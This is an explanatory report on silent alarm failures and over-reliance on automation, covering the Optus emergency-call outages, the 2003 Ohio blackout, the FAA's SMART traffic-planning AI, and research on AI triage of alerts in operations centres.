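Rue halted further network changes after the outage, began round-the-clock monitoring of emergency calls by state, and required staff to escalate any customer report that Triple Zero had failed. The board accepted all 21 of Schott's recommendations. Optus's chairman said staff would face financial penalties and in some cases dismissal, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Punishing staff could make them slower to admit that an upgrade has gone wrong.

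TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) reported that Optus was making about 2,000 test calls a day by February 2026. Optus was also moving the operations centre from Chennai, India, back to Australia, which it had decided to do before the outage. Finding the numbers of people whose emergency calls had failed now took about 90 minutes instead of 12 hours.

The test calls are probably the most valuable of these changes. They check whether emergency calls get through, as TCS's alarm did in 2014, and they don't depend on anyone interpreting an alert correctly. Optus spreads them across the roughly 340 regions of a standard statistical map of Australia. If it spreads them evenly, each region gets about six a day, or one every four hours. An outage across several states would show up within minutes, but one confined to a single region could go undetected for hours.

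The Australian Communications and Media Authority sued Optus over the outage in July 2026, according to SBS News' *ACMA sues Optus over 2025 network outage and failed Triple Zero calls* (2026). The regulator had already penalised the company $12 million for breaking the same emergency-call rules during a nationwide outage in 2023.

Optus's network failed again on 11 September 2026, for 76 minutes across three states, as reported in The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026). A hardware failure at an exchange caused the outage, according to iTnews' *Optus outage attributed to hardware failure at exchange*. Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) reports that Optus said it had responded "immediately".

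Both Optus outages blocked emergency calls at a similar rate, a little over 30 an hour. The 2026 outage did far less damage mainly because it ended sooner. The shorter duration is encouraging, but it is not a clear test of the new monitoring, because the 2026 fault also disrupted ordinary voice calls. In 2025, ordinary calls had recovered within minutes, leaving little for staff or customers to notice.

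## The Ohio control room whose alarms failed silently in 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software for FirstEnergy's power grid in northern Ohio stopped working. Unlike the staff at Telstra and Optus, who received alarms and did not follow them up, FirstEnergy's operators received none. They assumed this meant the grid was healthy and dismissed callers who told them otherwise. Less than two hours after the last alarm, FirstEnergy's failing lines set off the worst blackout in North American history.

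The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada lost 18.9 million working hours, and its economic output fell 0.7% that month.

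### How the alarms stopped

Devices at power plants and substations measure voltages and power flows, and record whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. A central computer system collects the readings, often every few seconds, and raises an alarm if a breaker changes position unexpectedly or a measurement crosses a limit. Operators depend on these alarms because nobody can watch every reading at once.

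FirstEnergy's system, the XA/21 from General Electric (GE), had been in service since 1995. Its alarm program stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), a GE manager explains that the error occurred only when two processes wrote to the same data within milliseconds of each other. The corrupted data put the alarm program into an infinite loop, so it kept running but never finished the alarm it was working on. GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the error and could reproduce it only by slowing the software down.

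New readings piled up behind the stalled alarm. At 2:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and the system automatically moved everything, including the stalled program, to a backup server. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

Most of the central system still worked, and it kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. However, it had no alarm for a failure of the alarms themselves. FirstEnergy's operators could have found an open breaker by calling up the right screen, but they didn't know they needed to look.

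### What the computer staff did not pass on

The system paged FirstEnergy's computer support staff when remote terminals began to fail at 2:20, and again when each server failed, but the pages did not mention the alarm program. NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, found that support staff did not know about the alarm failure for about 40 minutes, until the second server went down. Its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, lists the lack of any system for detecting an alarm failure among the causes.

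The staff restarted the main server by 3:08. Diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, so they believed they had fixed it, but the alarm program was still frozen. They had not told the operators about the server failures, and they did not ask whether alarms were arriving again.

That question would probably have exposed the problem, because the support staff should have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, and the operators could have told them that no alarm had arrived for almost an hour. FirstEnergy told investigators that its support staff first learned of the alarm problem at 3:42, when an operator reported it.

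By then the only way to restore the alarms was to shut down and restart the whole system. The operators decided against this because the grid was precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information. Staff restarted the system early the next morning, and the alarms came back.

### The calls that contradicted the screens

The Task Force used telephone recordings to reconstruct what the operators heard. The main lines in the table carried 345,000 volts. A line "trips" when its breakers disconnect it automatically. American Electric Power (AEP) was a neighbouring company, and MISO and PJM were regional organisations that oversaw grid reliability.

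| Time (p.m.) | On the grid | What callers reported | How FirstEnergy's operators responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | 2:32: AEP, which owns part of the line, asks about the trip | They had seen nothing; they discussed it at 2:51 but did not pursue it |
| 3:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips and stays off | 3:19: AEP calls again about the 2:27 trip, with confirmation from the site | No alarm, so they saw no problem |
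| 3:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips and stays off | From 3:35: two power plants, a dispatcher and another FirstEnergy control centre report disturbances; MISO warns of a possible overload | One operator suspects local lines or "somebody else's problem" |
| 3:41 | Star–South Canton line stays off after tripping again | 3:42: Perry nuclear plant reports more voltage swings; 3:45: AEP calls about the line and other overloads | 3:42: an operator tells support staff the computers are not updating; 3:45: operators recognise that the line is out |
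| 3:42 to 3:59 | Smaller lines fail around Akron | 3:46: Perry says it may soon shut down; 3:56: PJM says the Sammis–Star line is overloaded | They cannot confirm the overload and think AEP has lost equipment |
| 4:06 | Sammis–Star line trips | | The blackout begins to spread |

At 3:41 the lights in FirstEnergy's own control building flickered as it lost grid power and switched to its emergency supply.

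The FirstEnergy operators' confidence also affected AEP. One minute after the 3:19 call, AEP took FirstEnergy's lack of alarms as evidence against a correct fault record from its own substation and dismissed the record as a "fluke", although a technician there had verified the trip.

A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree but mistakenly reported a neighbouring line, which the operators could see was still carrying power. This would have made it harder to tell which reports to believe.

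MISO was supposed to provide a second view of the grid, but its main analysis tool wasn't working either. An analyst had stopped the tool from running automatically every five minutes while he fixed a problem, then forgot to turn the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 2:40, but incorrect information about a different line kept the tool from working properly for another hour. MISO also received alarms about FirstEnergy's breakers, but its operators missed them. The alarms didn't identify the affected line, so the operators would have had to look it up.

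### Whether the operators should have known

The Ohio blackout is the clearest documented case of reliance on silent alarms because the recordings show an operator using the absence of alarms as a reason to reject a true report. Such reliance is only a possibility in the LaGuardia case.

The operators had some reason to trust the system. GE said its customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering this error. FirstEnergy said its staff had never seen this kind of failure. The alarm display also looked the same as it would on a normal afternoon.

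FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before in other ways. One employee told investigators that such failures were not unusual and that this one "did not surprise him". An operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 2:14. If the operator wrote it then, he or she knew about the failure almost an hour before the first line was lost for good. But the operator may have added the entry later, and nothing indicates that he or she told anyone at the time.

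When both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on some chart recorders drew flat lines. The operators rarely shared such clues. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall from the others.

A rough calculation shows how much the phone calls should have changed the operators' minds. Suppose the alarm system is down 1 time in 1,000, a working system reports every line failure, and a caller who reports one is wrong 1 time in 100. After one call that contradicts the screens, it is about ten times as likely that the caller is mistaken as that the alarm system is down, but after a second, independent call, it is about ten times as likely that the alarm system is down.

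On these hypothetical figures, the operators could reasonably have believed their screens over AEP's first call, but only if they also checked the breaker. There was already about a 1 in 11 chance that they were working without alarms, and they only had to open the right screen to check. AEP's second call came from the same company but included new evidence from the site. It was no longer reasonable to rely on the absence of alarms once several other callers reported disturbances just after 3:35.

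### How much the alarm failure explains

The first three main lines to stay off tripped because they touched overgrown trees, while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits. The alarm failure did not bring down any lines. If FirstEnergy had cleared the trees, the three lines would probably have stayed in service, and the alarm failure might have been only a computer problem.

The Task Force groups the causes under four headings: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its operators' lack of awareness that afternoon, the trees, and weak support from the regional organisations. The second heading includes both the alarm failure and FirstEnergy's failure to simulate regularly what would happen if it lost another line or generator. FirstEnergy did not run this check after a large generator shut down at 1:31, well before the alarms stopped.

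A working alarm at 3:05 would have shown the operators that they had lost a line, but not how dangerous the loss was. No line was yet above its normal limit, but the grid could no longer safely withstand certain further losses, and the rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct that. The operators would have needed the simulation to see the danger. A second alarm at 3:32 would have been harder to underestimate, and they would still have had 34 minutes to act.

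Investigators calculated that operators could have prevented the wider blackout by deliberately cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total demand, whereas the blackout affected 61,800 megawatts. Counting only the power lost, the cut was worth making if the chance of a full blackout without it was above about 1 in 40.

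The operators probably would not have disconnected customers in time. They knew by 3:45 that their grid was in serious trouble, which left 20 minutes to act, but they never declared an emergency or began disconnecting customers. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for this and few breakers that could do it by remote control. Its operators had never practised for a major emergency on a simulator. The Task Force also recommended protecting operators who disconnect customers under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, since fear of blame could make them hesitate.

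Because the alarms failed, the operators lost about 40 minutes in which they could have prevented the blackout, but better alarms alone might not have saved the grid. Clearing the trees seems more likely to have worked. Automatic disconnection would also have helped, because it would not have required the operators to understand what was happening.

### Proving that an alarm system is alive

A *heartbeat* is a regular signal that a program sends to show it is still working. A separate monitor, often called a *watchdog*, restarts a timer each time the signal arrives and warns the operators if the timer runs out. With a signal every ten seconds and a 30-second timer, FirstEnergy's operators could have learned of the failure by about 2:15, some 50 minutes before the first line failed and stayed out of service.

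The heartbeat has to stop when alarm processing stops. FirstEnergy's server ran for 27 minutes after the alarm program stalled, so a heartbeat from the server would have looked normal during that time. A heartbeat from the alarm program could also mislead if it came from a part of the program outside the infinite loop. A safer design sends the heartbeat only after the program has finished processing an alarm. Better still, the monitor can feed in a harmless test event every minute and check that an alarm reaches the operators' screens. This tests the whole path, as Optus's test calls now do for emergency calls.

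NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* now requires North American companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of organisations with MISO's role.

The monitor does not have to be a separate system. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the drafters removed the word "independent" from the rule, but the monitor must not fail at the same time as the alarm processor. A monitor on the same server would have been enough in Ohio, because it would have had those 27 minutes to warn someone. A separate monitor is safer when the whole server can lock up.

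NERC was slow to write the rule. It began the project in 2009 and appointed a new drafting team in April 2015, according to its *RTMAC SAR White Paper* (2015). Electric Energy Online reports that NERC had already been enforcing a standard for clearing trees since June 2007. A heartbeat costs much less than clearing trees along thousands of miles of line, so cost seems an unlikely reason for the delay.

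Companies also submit disturbance reports to the authorities after losing control-system functions for more than 30 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst (2018), one of the regional bodies that work with NERC. These reports help the industry learn from failures, but they don't help operators during one. A rule requiring such reports would not have made FirstEnergy's support staff tell the operators that the servers had failed. The Task Force recommended training support staff to understand what operators need and setting procedures for telling operators about computer problems.

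### Silent failures since 2003

GE sent more than 100 utilities a fix for the software error, and by April 2004 the error had not appeared anywhere else. Alarms have also gone silent for other reasons. On 1 January 2016, a database-checking program at Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which oversees part of the central American grid, began switching off alarms for some major lines and equipment. The analysis software then stopped reporting overloads on them. SPP reported the violation in December 2017, according to Certrec's *Summary of NERC Penalties*.

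A heartbeat check would probably not have caught this failure, because the alarm system was still running and could report problems elsewhere. To find a partial failure, engineers have to compare the alarms that should be active with those that are, or test each one.

Wider control-system failures are fairly common. In 2017, ReliabilityFirst analysed 107 new and past outages, some of which involved a complete loss of monitoring and control. But many such outages do trigger alarms. NERC's *Loss of Monitoring Control due to Power Supply Failure* (2019) describes a case in which a backup generator failed to take over during maintenance, and the system sent the operator an alarm while it was still running on batteries.

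Testing cannot rule out hidden faults. NERC's *Loss of Energy Management System Functionality due to Server Resource Deadlock* (2022) describes antivirus software that locked up a company's control-system servers. The fault had not appeared on the test servers because their workload was different. Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* reports that a 2025 NERC document describes a communication failure between control centres that left several organisations without monitoring and control. PJM (2025) included "robust heartbeat protocols" among the lessons.

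## AI advice for air traffic controllers

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using an AI system called SMART to plan air traffic around Washington, and in November it said it would extend SMART to all 22 en route centres. SMART forecasts congestion and recommends changes to routes and departure times. It doesn't warn controllers that two aircraft are about to collide. Nobody has yet shown that people rely on SMART too much, but in earlier experiments professional controllers often missed conflicts that their automated aid failed to point out.

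### What SMART predicts and recommends

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a system that uses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict traffic flows before flights depart. SMART then recommends routes and departure times, and updates both during the day. It combines about 200 streams of data, including the number of controllers on duty, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026).

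Suppose that 50 flights are due to enter a block of airspace within an hour, but thunderstorms limit its controllers to 40. SMART might recommend holding six flights at their gates and sending four around the storm. Without a forecast, the FAA might have to slow or turn flights already in the air, which uses more fuel.

The "potential conflicts" in the FAA's description of SMART are conflicts in schedules and routes, unlike those that trigger a conflict alert, as AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* explains. *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA intends SMART to find some of these weeks ahead, though the first stage dealt mainly with same-day delays.

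The software company Air Space Intelligence is building SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract. MeriTalk reports that the contract also covers a second platform, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes as the new technological backbone of the FAA's national command centre.

### Who accepts or rejects the advice

A recommendation passes through several people before it affects a flight, by Ryan's account:

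1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The recommendations then go to individual air traffic facilities.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to carry them out.
4. Controllers handle the resulting traffic and keep the aircraft apart.

The controller at the radar screen doesn't normally decide whether to accept SMART's advice. That makes SMART very different from TCAS, which instructs pilots directly.

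SMART can still affect safety, because it influences how many aircraft a controller has to handle at once. Better planning might ease the kind of pressure the Washington tower was under before the Potomac collision. But the FAA also lists making the most of existing capacity and creating room for new airlines among SMART's benefits. If SMART uses better forecasts to fit more flights into the same airspace, controllers will have less slack when a forecast is wrong.

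Several layers of human review protect much less if each reviewer assumes someone else has checked. Suppose three reviewers would each catch 80% of bad recommendations. If they work independently, fewer than 1% get past all three. If each relies on the others and catches only 20%, about half get through. At Nokia, three reviewers missed the omission that led to the 2025 Optus outage.

### The first results

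By 10 November, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each, the FAA said in a statement reported by Ryan. The savings total 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons over 50 days. This is a small result, because SMART helped reroute fewer than four flights a day around three airports that together handle well over a thousand.

These savings depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the change. If SMART predicts congestion, managers reroute the flights and no congestion appears, the advice may have prevented it, or the reroute may have been unnecessary. Wickens and colleagues faced the same difficulty in judging conflict alerts.

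The figures also cover only flights that managers rerouted. Without the number of recommendations managers rejected, and what happened afterwards, the figures can't show whether managers are judging the advice well or simply passing it on.

### The case for SMART

Airlines and the FAA often plan with different data and may discover a problem only when flights are at the gate, taxiing or airborne. A shared forecast should let them agree on a solution earlier, when there are more options. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford made the general case to Reuters: "We'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools" (*FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*, The Jerusalem Post).

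Air Space Intelligence and Thales, two companies that worked on SMART, said it would not make second-by-second safety decisions in place of controllers, according to E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered "hell no" when asked whether he would replace a controller with AI, Travel Tomorrow reports.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI will direct aircraft. It also gives a manager far more time to question a SMART recommendation than a controller has to question a conflict alert. But keeping a person in charge doesn't by itself prevent over-reliance. The operators in Ohio were fully in charge of their grid when they dismissed reports that contradicted their screens.

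### What the critics fear

On 9 October 2026, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they predict *automation bias*, a tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, especially when overworked. They cite a 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Manzey and point out that air traffic control is already short-staffed. They had also heard that front-line safety workers learned of the rollout only days in advance or not at all.

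The prediction is plausible, but the letter includes no case of anyone wrongly accepting SMART's advice. It also doesn't distinguish between managers and controllers. Managers who approve recommendations could develop automation bias towards SMART. Controllers would more likely be affected indirectly, if managers accepted a bad forecast and controllers got too much traffic as a result.

The lawmakers' questions are stronger than their prediction. They ask whether the FAA completed a formal safety assessment, how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and how much weight staff should give its advice. They also ask whether controllers can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records overrides. The answers would help show whether human review of SMART is more than a formality.

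The controllers' union told Daleo that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART. This is a weakness, because controllers know many of the local problems that a forecast could miss. Major airlines were involved and largely supportive, though some in the industry doubted that the system was mature enough. In *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, Rose (2026) reports that other critics say SMART won't solve the bigger problems in air traffic control.

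Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for the system's suspension on the day it launched (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026).

Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation of SMART would come before any nationwide rollout, but the FAA announced the expansion after 50 days. According to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, the announcement did not address their questions about testing and training, and House Democrats were still asking about both on 24 November. The early expansion makes it harder to compare centres that use SMART with centres that don't, though it doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

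### What happens when a conflict aid fails

The best evidence of over-reliance among controllers comes from simulations of a different kind of tool, one that points out aircraft on conflicting paths. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers on simulated "free flight", in which pilots choose their own routes. In the first of two experiments, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and controllers were less likely to detect a particular conflict with it than without it.

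Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management*, studied 12 fully qualified controllers in four 30-minute scenarios. Some aircraft chose their own routes, while the controllers directed the rest. With a reliable aid, controllers found conflicts faster and more accurately than without one. Controllers detected only 25% of conflicts when the aid was prone to misses and 50% when it was prone to false alarms. With so few controllers, the direction of these results matters more than the exact percentages.

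When the aid missed conflicts, controllers did worse than they did without any aid, which is good evidence that they relied too much on its silence. The result for false alarms is harder to interpret, because controllers may have stopped trusting the aid, or they may have spent so much time checking false conflicts that they overlooked real ones.

A conflict-detection aid can be worth having even if it causes over-reliance. Suppose controllers working alone would find 90% of conflicts, and that with an aid they act on every conflict it finds but notice only 25% of those it misses. If the aid finds 99% of conflicts, the controllers and the aid together find 99.25%. If the aid finds less than about 87%, the controllers would do better without it.

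Even when the aid is good, controllers who rely on it too much miss conflicts they would otherwise have found. If they kept searching as carefully as before, they would find 90% of the conflicts that the aid missed, and together they and the aid would find 99.9% of all conflicts. When they relax, seven and a half times as many conflicts get through. This would be easy to overlook, because the overall record would still be much better than the 90% that controllers find without the aid.

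Free flight, in which pilots choose their own routes, probably made the controllers in the experiments more dependent on the aid. Controllers in the field study by Wickens and colleagues could often anticipate conflicts, which is much easier when aircraft are following the controller's own instructions. The experiments are therefore a better guide to future systems in which controllers supervise traffic they don't direct than to most of today's control rooms.

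### Whether controllers accept a machine's solution

Once a conflict is found, someone must decide which aircraft should turn, climb or descend. Researchers have long worried that controllers would under-rely on automation by rejecting a computer's solution even when it was good.

One way to get controllers to accept advice is to make it resemble what they would have done anyway. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) tested this with 16 controllers in *Strategic Conformance*. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution. Controllers more often accepted advice that matched their own approach, and they responded to it faster.

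Researchers in the European project MAHALO, which ended in 2022, trained machine-learning models on controllers' solutions and tested the models' advice on professional controllers in simulations. They varied how closely the advice matched a controller's style and how much the display explained it. They found no simple rule for raising acceptance, so designers can't assume that matching a controller's style or explaining the advice more fully will be enough.

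Higher acceptance of an aid's advice isn't always an improvement. A second opinion is valuable partly because it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. If a controller and an aid each miss 10% of conflicts independently, only 1% of conflicts are missed by both. If the aid has been trained to match the controller's judgement exactly, both could miss the same 10%, and the aid's agreement would give the controller false confidence. A personalised aid may be safer for choosing between several good solutions than for checking whether a solution is safe.

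### How British controllers learn a tool's weaknesses

Working controllers have years to learn where a tool fails. Procter and Rouncefield (2025, *Trustworthy AI*) watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. The work is part of Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents to manage aircraft in controlled airspace, but the tools they observed were ones controllers already use.

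One of these tools warns when aircraft may come too close to each other within a set time. One controller recalled that "at least half" of the conflicts it showed during climb planning "were never conflicts". The skill was in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts to know what was real". Another controller said 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but had learned to be cautious in situations where it had caused trouble before.

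The two figures need not contradict each other, because the 90% may include the times when the tool was correctly silent. The controllers may also have had different tools or tasks in mind.

Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as a map of "trust contours", which mark where a tool deserves more or less trust. The idea is close to what Lee and See call resolution. Controllers gain this knowledge from experience, by swapping tips and by watching how colleagues use the equipment. Each *watch*, a team that works the same shifts, develops slightly different habits. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool can be useful without being perfect, provided that controllers can recognise when to doubt it.

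That conclusion seems right, but the study doesn't measure how accurate the controllers' maps are. A controller who correctly ignores false warnings might describe what they do in the same words as one who has begun to ignore true ones. The maps are also probably less accurate for misses, which controllers rarely see, than for false alarms.

Learned models could make it harder for controllers to keep track of where a tool fails. A fixed rule keeps failing in the same situations until someone rewrites it. When engineers retrain a model, it may improve on average but start to fail in new situations, and the controllers' experience would then mislead them. Procter and Rouncefield want AI agents to be transparent enough for controllers to see how the agents' behaviour depends on circumstances, and want controllers to be trained on the agents' weaknesses. Developers could also tell controllers,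 after each update, which situations the model now handles worse.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the main requirements come from M-25-21, a 2025 White House memorandum on how federal agencies use AI. The lawmakers noted in their letter that the memorandum lists AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment with independent review, and train operators sufficiently. The lawmakers asked whether the Transportation Department had classified SMART as high-impact. If it had not, or if it had waived any requirement, they asked for the written reasons.

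The memorandum's safeguards are meant for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for important decisions. The FAA can argue that SMART doesn't qualify because its managers make the decisions and its controllers keep aircraft apart. But if managers accept nearly everything SMART recommends, its output has become a principal basis for their decisions, even if the procedure leaves those decisions to them. Whether the safeguards should apply therefore depends partly on how much people rely on SMART. That is hard to know before the system is in use, so it would be safer to treat it as high-impact from the start.

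A 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, sorts AI into three levels: AI that assists a person (level 1), AI that works with a person in a team (level 2), and more autonomous AI (level 3). SMART would probably count as level 1, while agents that manage aircraft would be at a higher level. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover only levels 1 and 2.

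EASA's guidance requires that a person be in charge. It also calls on developers to explain a system's output in a way users can apply, and to tell users when the system is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. The last requirement addresses a problem that occurred at LaGuardia, where the display did not make clear to controllers that the software had lost track of the fire trucks. This requirement would be harder to meet with AI, because a model can be wrong in a situation that the monitoring software classifies as normal.

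### How to find out whether people over-rely on SMART

A high acceptance rate would not prove that managers over-rely on SMART. If 95% of its recommendations are good, a manager who judges every one correctly accepts 95%, while one who never checks accepts 100%. To find out whether managers catch the bad 5%, the FAA would need to record the outcome of each recommendation as well as the manager's decision.

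The FAA could also ask managers to write down their own plan for a sample of busy periods before they see SMART's recommendation. Managers who regularly abandoned a better plan after seeing the recommendation would be over-relying on it, while those who regularly kept a worse one would be under-relying on it. The FAA would have to simulate both plans to compare them, since only one can be used.

Testing whether managers catch the rarest and most serious errors would require a simulator. The FAA could give managers a SMART forecast that missed a storm or used the wrong staffing figures, and compare how many noticed the problem with how many noticed it when working without SMART. Metzger and Parasuraman made a similar comparison with conflict-detection aids. The test should include managers who are short of staff, because the lawmakers expect them to rely on the system most.

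## AI that sorts alarms in operations centres

In 2018, Telstra's staff overlooked an important alarm among about 26,000 others, and in the 2014 US 911 outage, software ranked thousands of important alarms too low. A machine-learning model can help with both problems by sorting alarms before anyone reads them. But if the model closes an important alarm by mistake, staff see the same clear screen as if nothing had happened.

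Most research on such models comes from *security operations centres*, where analysts look for signs that someone has broken into an organisation's computers. Like telephone companies, these centres get far more alerts than staff can read, and nearly all of them are nuisance alerts or false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and cites one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

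### How a model sorts alarms

Systems combine the following steps in different ways and orders:

1. The model groups alarms that probably belong together, based on their timing and the devices involved. A design called DeepCASE compares the events leading up to each alert and groups alerts with similar histories, so an analyst can judge a whole group at once.
2. It ranks alarms by how likely they are to matter. It learns this from past alarms that staff have already judged, using details such as the type of alarm, the time of day and how often similar ones have occurred. Some systems also give more weight to important equipment.
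3. It closes alarms that score below a threshold. Designers typically try to close as many as possible while wrongly closing less than 2% of those that matter.
4. It proposes a cause for the alarms that remain. *TN-AutoRCA* (2025) describes a system that gives the alarms and a map of the network to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model then names the faulty equipment and suggests a repair.

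*EvoCause* (2026) gives an example of the last step from a telephone network. At 3:22:04, one device reported "Physical Port Down" and "Link Down". Eleven seconds later, another device reported that it had lost a connection. Experts labelled the port failure as the cause and the other two alarms as symptoms. The first two alarms arrived at the same time, so a model could not identify the cause from timing alone. It would also need the information that a port failure brings down the link.

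A model trained on people's past decisions can also learn their mistakes. Ndichu and colleagues point out that tired analysts may have misjudged some of the training examples. If staff had stopped responding to a certain alarm because it was usually false, the model would learn to close it even when it was true. The cry-wolf effect would then continue after those staff had left.

### Ten thousand alarms a day

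Suppose a centre gets 10,000 alarms a day, of which 10 matter. A model closes 95% of all alarms, including 1% of those that matter. Reading an alarm takes one minute.

| | Alarms per day | Alarms that matter | Share that matter | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sorting | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 167 hours |
| Left for staff | 500 | 9.9 | 2% | 8.3 hours |
| Closed by the model | 9,500 | 0.1 | 0.001% | None |

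Reading every alarm would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts, but one person can read nearly all the alarms that remain after the model filters them. If the centre previously had enough staff to read 2,000 randomly chosen alarms a day, they would have found an average of two of the ten that mattered, compared with 9.9 now. One in 50 of the remaining alarms is true, up from one in 1,000, which gives staff more reason to take each one seriously.

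With this sorting, nobody sees one important alarm every ten days, or about 36 a year. Staff have no good reason to look for it, because the chance that any given closed alarm matters is 1 in 95,000. Reading one is worthwhile only if the loss it could prevent is more than 95,000 times the cost of reading it.

Sorting therefore makes staff less likely to disregard alarms but more likely to rely on the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In an unsorted list, an overlooked alarm is still there when a customer calls to report a fault. If the model has closed the alarm, an operator who checks the screen may tell the customer that nothing is wrong, as FirstEnergy's operators told callers in Ohio.

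The 1% miss rate is an average, so the model could also be missing every fault of one rare kind. If that kind causes one in 100 important alarms, and the model closes all of those but no other important ones, its overall miss rate is still 1%. Staff will miss every such fault until someone outside the centre reports one.

### How accurate current systems are

Only nine of the survey's 87 main studies used evidence from real operations. The rest relied on public test data, simulations or other limited evidence. In one of the best field results, a system caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts at a single organisation, though some of the system's developers co-wrote the survey. Only one of the 87 studies tested its system in more than one environment, so there is little evidence that a good result at one centre would carry over to another.

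AI agents that investigate each alert are newer, and their results are much more mixed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs for such agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a recorded attack. Each agent could search the surrounding activity before deciding whether to close the alert or pass it to a person. The best design wrongly closed 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst 70%.

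The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that all was well, much as operators rely on the silence of an alarm. One agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3% when they returned some. An empty result may just mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Having an agent review its own work made matters worse. Across two designs, it corrected 41 wrong decisions but made 211 right ones wrong.

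Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a second agent challenges the first one's verdict without seeing its reasoning, and a third agent decides. The third agent closes an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the investigation is thorough enough. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people. If its error rates held in the worked example, staff would get only about 120 alarms a day but miss an important one every three days.

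That result deserves some caution because the test was unusually easy in one respect. Every alert from two web-server rules belonged to the attack, and these made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Simply passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the redesigned system. However, the main tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so current models might do better.

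A simple rule also did well in a test on telephone networks. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) compared ways of finding the faulty device in 40 incidents generated on a real network layout. A one-line rule that blamed whichever device sent the first critical alarm was right in 26 cases. A language model given the same information was right in 24, or 25 if it could also query the network map. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

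Most methods struggled most with power cuts at a site, because equipment without power can't send an alarm. Methods that considered only the devices sending alarms almost never found the cause. Two methods also used the network map to consider silent devices, and they found the cause in 100% and 83% of these cases. An AI that explains a storm of alarms should therefore look for equipment that ought to be reporting but isn't.

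A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* that language models without extra structure often invent facts and reason inconsistently about network faults. Staff who send an engineer to the wrong site because of a wrong explanation may lose more time than if they had no explanation.

None of these telephone studies measured how operators respond to a model's advice. The evidence for power networks is older and less direct. In a 2021 competition, AI agents running a simulated grid had to raise alarms for human operators, rather than sort the alarms that operators already receive.

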